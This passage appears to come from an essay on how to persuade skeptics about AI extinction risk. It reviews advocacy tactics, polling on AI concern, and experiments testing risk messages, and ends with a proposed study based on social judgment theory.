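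An organizer who spent about a year at PauseAI tried recruiting people over issues other than extinction and gave up. The organizer had expected recruits to become concerned about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to share the moral concerns. PauseAI got its material shared in "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. In a reply to Soares, the organizer now recommends leading with extinction in everything, even a protest about something as specific as Google DeepMind breaking its safety commitments. This is one person's experience, with no comparison campaign. It is also weak evidence on whether concern over copyright can turn into concern over extinction, because hardly any artists joined.

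### Good policy without agreement about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues have an answer to the objection that starting with familiar worries changes the subject, because their plan does not depend on persuading the public about extinction. They want worries about jobs, children and relationships to make AI a political priority. Politicians under that pressure might require safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic dangers. Their model is environmental policy, which grew out of separate concerns such as air quality and biodiversity. They admit the process could stall at age limits for chatbots, or provoke a backlash from industry, which could portray the campaign as a moral panic.

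Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped produce a law that places wide duties on online platforms, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. A law about losing control of superintelligence would still have to go further.

Soares objects that the remedies for deepfakes or bioterrorism are quite different from the remedy for superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar issues to that one. The strength of his objection depends on the policy a campaigner wants. Audits and liability rules could address both familiar harms and superintelligence. But people who cared only about chatbots harming teenagers would have little reason to demand a worldwide halt to superintelligence research.

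People can also work together without agreeing. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a 2026 protest in London at which PauseAI's organizing director spoke. The organizers cited the support of Global Action Plan, a group that had coordinated demonstrations against data centers the same weekend. Such an alliance doesn't require anyone to change their mind, but it may not outlast the shared demand. Opponents of a data center might stop protesting once the company agreed to build it somewhere else.

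### Honesty

A speaker who fears extinction and talks only about jobs may mislead an audience without saying anything false. Soares thinks this is both wrong and ineffective. He says arguments about a secondary issue tend to sound slightly off, for the same reasons the speaker considers it secondary. Listeners then decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something. If they suspect a hidden motive, they may even move away from the speaker's position, which is the boomerang effect the tactic was meant to prevent.

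This objection is to concealment, so speakers can still choose where to begin. Someone who worries about both jobs and extinction can start with jobs and mention that they also have a larger worry. Soares himself accepts that job loss and bioterrorism are real problems.

The textbook method of advocating a milder position is harder to reconcile with honesty. A speaker who thinks extinction is likely cannot sincerely argue that it is possible but improbable, even if that claim is the most likely to move Ana. Soares considers it cowardly for such a speaker to plead that even a very small chance would deserve attention. Someone who replied to him added that many listeners have learned to ignore arguments from tiny chances of huge disasters. A speaker can avoid both problems by giving one of their own reasons for the strong claim, such as how poorly developers understand their systems.

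### Miller's talk to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, tried another approach in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He kept the strong claim but chose supporting arguments to suit the audience. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and said that superintelligence would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with survival, putting the probability of extinction well above 50 percent.

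Miller noticed that many people seem unconcerned when he talks about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said machines able to do any job would leave every family dependent on welfare. AI companions would replace husbands and wives, he said, and AI tutors would teach children the values of secular programmers in California. He compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate. At the end he called for an immediate worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and for people to treat its developers as traitors.

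Miller conceded nothing on the scale of nine statements. His method is closer to the textbook's point about reference groups, since he presented opposition to superintelligence as something a loyal member of the audience's own group would feel. He thought the talk had gone well, citing good questions and interest from conservative media, but nobody measured the audience's views before and after.

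Fitting the reasons to the audience also raised a question of honesty. A reader of the published text asked whether Miller really shared the conference's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. He opposed replacing humanity with machines, and he thought people in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion. He had been open about his main concern, but some listeners probably left believing he agreed with them more than he did. Progressives can also hear the comparison with immigrants, because the talk is on YouTube.

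## What experiments and surveys on AI risk messages have found

Polls give very different estimates of how many people are skeptical of AI risk, depending on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released in September, found that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and about 2 percent gave no answer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

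Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the polls. Someone who accepts statement F, that AI could one day escape human control but probably won't, can worry about human survival and still call extinction unlikely, so only the second poll would count them as a skeptic.

The share of people without an opinion also varies. In 2026 the polling company YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Forty-one percent were concerned and 45 percent were not, which leaves about 14 percent unsure. None of these figures measures the latitude of non-commitment, because a person who has hardly thought about AI can still tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned".

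People who worry about AI may not be worried about losing control of it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

Concern has also begun to divide along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent in 2026. Almost all of the change so far has been among liberals, but if doubting the danger becomes part of being a conservative, more skeptics will resemble Ben.

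In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while 14 percent were not sure. This supports the premise that messages about present harms fall outside most people's latitude of rejection, although Pew did not report results for skeptics separately.

However, many people who agree that AI is dangerous don't treat it as a priority. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but still left AI off that list, so campaigners don't need to convince this group that the risk is real.

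### Different reasons for doubt

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it put the statement to 1,101 new people and asked them to explain their answers. The sample was not representative of the country. In it, 342 people disagreed, and their explanations often contained more than one reason:

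- 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, often climate change.
- 23.4 percent denied that AI would cause extinction.
- 21.6 percent said that AI was not a threat yet.
- 8.8 percent said that people would keep AI under control.

People who put other problems first may accept that AI is dangerous and object only to making it a higher priority. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". More evidence that AI could kill everyone may not change their minds, because they are asking why AI should come before problems that seem more urgent. If people deny that AI could cause extinction, arguing that the risk is urgent is pointless until they find it believable.

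Both people would tick "disagree", so their answers don't show where they stand on the scale of nine statements. The first person might accept F or even G, while the second probably rejects everything from G onward. A message about present harms might persuade the first person that AI deserves attention now, but it would not answer the second person's objection.

The "not yet" objection is the most dated. One respondent doubted the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably transcribe text messages. AI has improved a lot since then, and some people who raised this objection may have changed their minds without hearing a campaign message. Rethink Priorities also warns that people's explanations may be rationalizations, in which case answering the stated objection would not win them over.

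### Which messages people prefer

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice to lead with jobs and children. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They recruited 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition. Each participant answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could rate every message highly.

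The theme of jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The result is useful to someone who has one advertisement to run and wants people to notice it. But the extinction messages could have ranked last even if all 18 messages were persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not ask what participants believed before and after reading. They compared participants by characteristics such as age, sex and vote, but not by how dangerous the participants thought AI was. The test therefore cannot show whether skeptics prefer messages about jobs, or whether any message changed a skeptic's mind.

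With only three messages per theme, one poor message can also lower the whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different extinction messages might also have scored better.

Two other findings complicate the advice. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. This result fits poorly with the theory that people turn away from reminders of death. It also suggests that messages about a catastrophic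 danger can appeal to conservatives if the danger is familiar.

### Whether extinction messages change beliefs

The best evidence on beliefs comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they ran three online experiments to test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States.

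Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

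The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read extinction headlines and the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
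| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

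Extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In the May experiment, readers of these headlines also expected immediate harms to matter less, a possible sign of distraction, but the larger June experiment did not replicate this result. Campaigners who talk about extinction therefore have little reason to fear that they will distract the public from concerns about jobs.

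The headlines also did not backfire on average, even though participants rated existential harms as much less likely than immediate ones. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that extinction messages fail because people reject them. It is weaker evidence about committed skeptics, because the published averages could hide a few readers whose views moved away from the message.

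Hoes and Gilardi also used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions whose answers rise and fall together. Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, which supports the objection that job loss and extinction do not lie on one scale.

The experiments included the groups needed to check whether headlines about immediate harms make people more worried about extinction. That comparison would directly test whether messages about present harms prepare people for the claim about extinction, at least over a few minutes. The article focuses on the reverse, how headlines about extinction affect worry about immediate harms, but the data are public, so another researcher could make the comparison.

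Hou, Hao and colleagues used longer texts in their experiment for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

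Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. There was overwhelming evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, with a factor of about 147,000. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to an extinction message. So the packet made people think worse of AI, but it may not have convinced them of the claim that matters most to people who fear extinction.

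Hou and colleagues measured how these readers changed from before to after, without comparing them with the 718 people who read neutral packets. For safety testing and loss of control, they also asked different questions the second time, which could explain some of the change. They did not test whether people's earlier views of AI altered the effect.

In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson had 100 people, including 20 friends and relatives, each read one of four short explainers, then asked them whether their concern had changed. One explainer listed experts' warnings, one explained how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, one compared superintelligence to a situation in ordinary life, and one told a story about gradually losing control. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. The story had the highest average, but the differences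 between the texts were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Wilson had no comparison group that read something else and did not measure concern beforehand. People asked "did this make you more concerned?" right after reading a warning can easily guess the expected answer, and friends of the researcher may want to give it. His figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people changed their minds, and it doesn't show whether any skeptics did.

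### Newcomers and experts

Nate Soares argues for stating the danger of extinction plainly, and he has helped measure the effect of doing so. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

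In the surveys, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. This makes the shift look larger than it was, because people answered by choosing a range and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

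The estimates of people who had heard little about the subject changed most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. That is too few people to show that the event made experts less worried.

This audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93 percent already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, and only about six people did not. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who left early were the least impressed, the results overstate the talk's effect. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree after an hour with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

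Kestin and Soares checked whether people's starting estimates predicted whose estimates would change, and found no significant relationship. Tests of whether prior position matters are rare, but this one is weak because the sample was small and anyone who began in the highest range had no room to move up. It also used only each person's own position, so it can't distinguish Ana from Ben, who have the same one.

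Familiarity with AI risk isn't a measure of a person's latitudes either. A newcomer may have no settled view, as is true of Ana on several statements, or may find the whole idea ridiculous. An expert may consider a wide range of estimates reasonable. Newcomers may also change their views more just because the arguments are new to them.

Experts were also hard to persuade in an experiment by Field (2025), reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academic researchers. Many were skeptics. Of those surveyed, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42 percent that human-level AI was too far away to worry about. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least a fifth must have agreed both that people overstate these risks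 and that researchers should be concerned about them, so quite a few skeptics accept a modest claim about the danger while rejecting stronger ones.

Participants rated nine statements about AI safety, read one of four texts at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about advanced technology. The fourth, a news article that did not mention extinction, served as a control. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. He did not report whether the skeptics responded differently from the rest, which would have been useful because few other experiments have included so many skeptics.

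The idea that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives has been tested more rigorously on other subjects. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about themselves in a possible future. One experiment, with 1,007 people, concerned cuts to science funding, which in the story delayed the participant's appointment with a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, concerned a cyberattack on satellites. In each, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated.

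The personal stories made both problems feel closer than the experts' stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their effects on policy views were less consistent. Compared with the experts' stories, they raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, they did not significantly raise support for science funding.

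"Closeness" here means how near a danger feels to one's own life, rather than the distance between a message and one's own position. Ben might write a vivid story about losing control of an AI system at work and still consider it fiction. Effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the issue, as they were at Harvard. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test whether people who had opposed a policy and people who had favored it responded differently.

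### The missing experiment

None of these researchers measured which positions each person would accept and reject, so none could test whether a message works better when it falls outside a person's latitude of rejection. A test would need a single scale, such as the probability that AI will permanently end human control within 50 years. Participants would first give their own estimate, then the highest estimate they find reasonable and the lowest they find absurd. They would also answer separate questions about their ego-involvement.

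Suppose Ana and Ben both say 5 percent. Ana considers anything up to 20 percent reasonable and anything above 80 percent absurd, while Ben's limits are 8 and 15 percent. The researchers would randomly assign people to read the same article with an estimate of 2, 10, 30, 60 or 95 percent, or an article on an unrelated subject. In the usual version of social judgment theory, 60 percent should move Ana most, while Ben should respond best to 10 percent and barely move, or move away, at 30. If Ana and Ben instead respond alike at every distance, their latitudes predict no more than a simpler curve in which persuasion rises with distance and then falls. Because exact figures leave little room for assimilation or contrast, some articles should also express the estimate in words, such as "a serious chance", and the researchers should ask readers what number they think the writer had in mind.

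The experiment would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. To detect a difference of that size between a message's effect on people like Ana and its effect on people like Ben, it would need about 500 of each kind per group. With five messages and a control, that comes to 6,000 people, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

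A second stage could test the advice to start with familiar harms. Some participants would read about jobs, others would read that developers do not fully understand their systems, and a control group would read something unrelated. A week later, all of them would read the same extinction message. If the advice is right, the first two groups should accept that message more readily than the control group. A month later, the researchers would ask for everyone's estimates again and ask where AI ranks among their political priorities.
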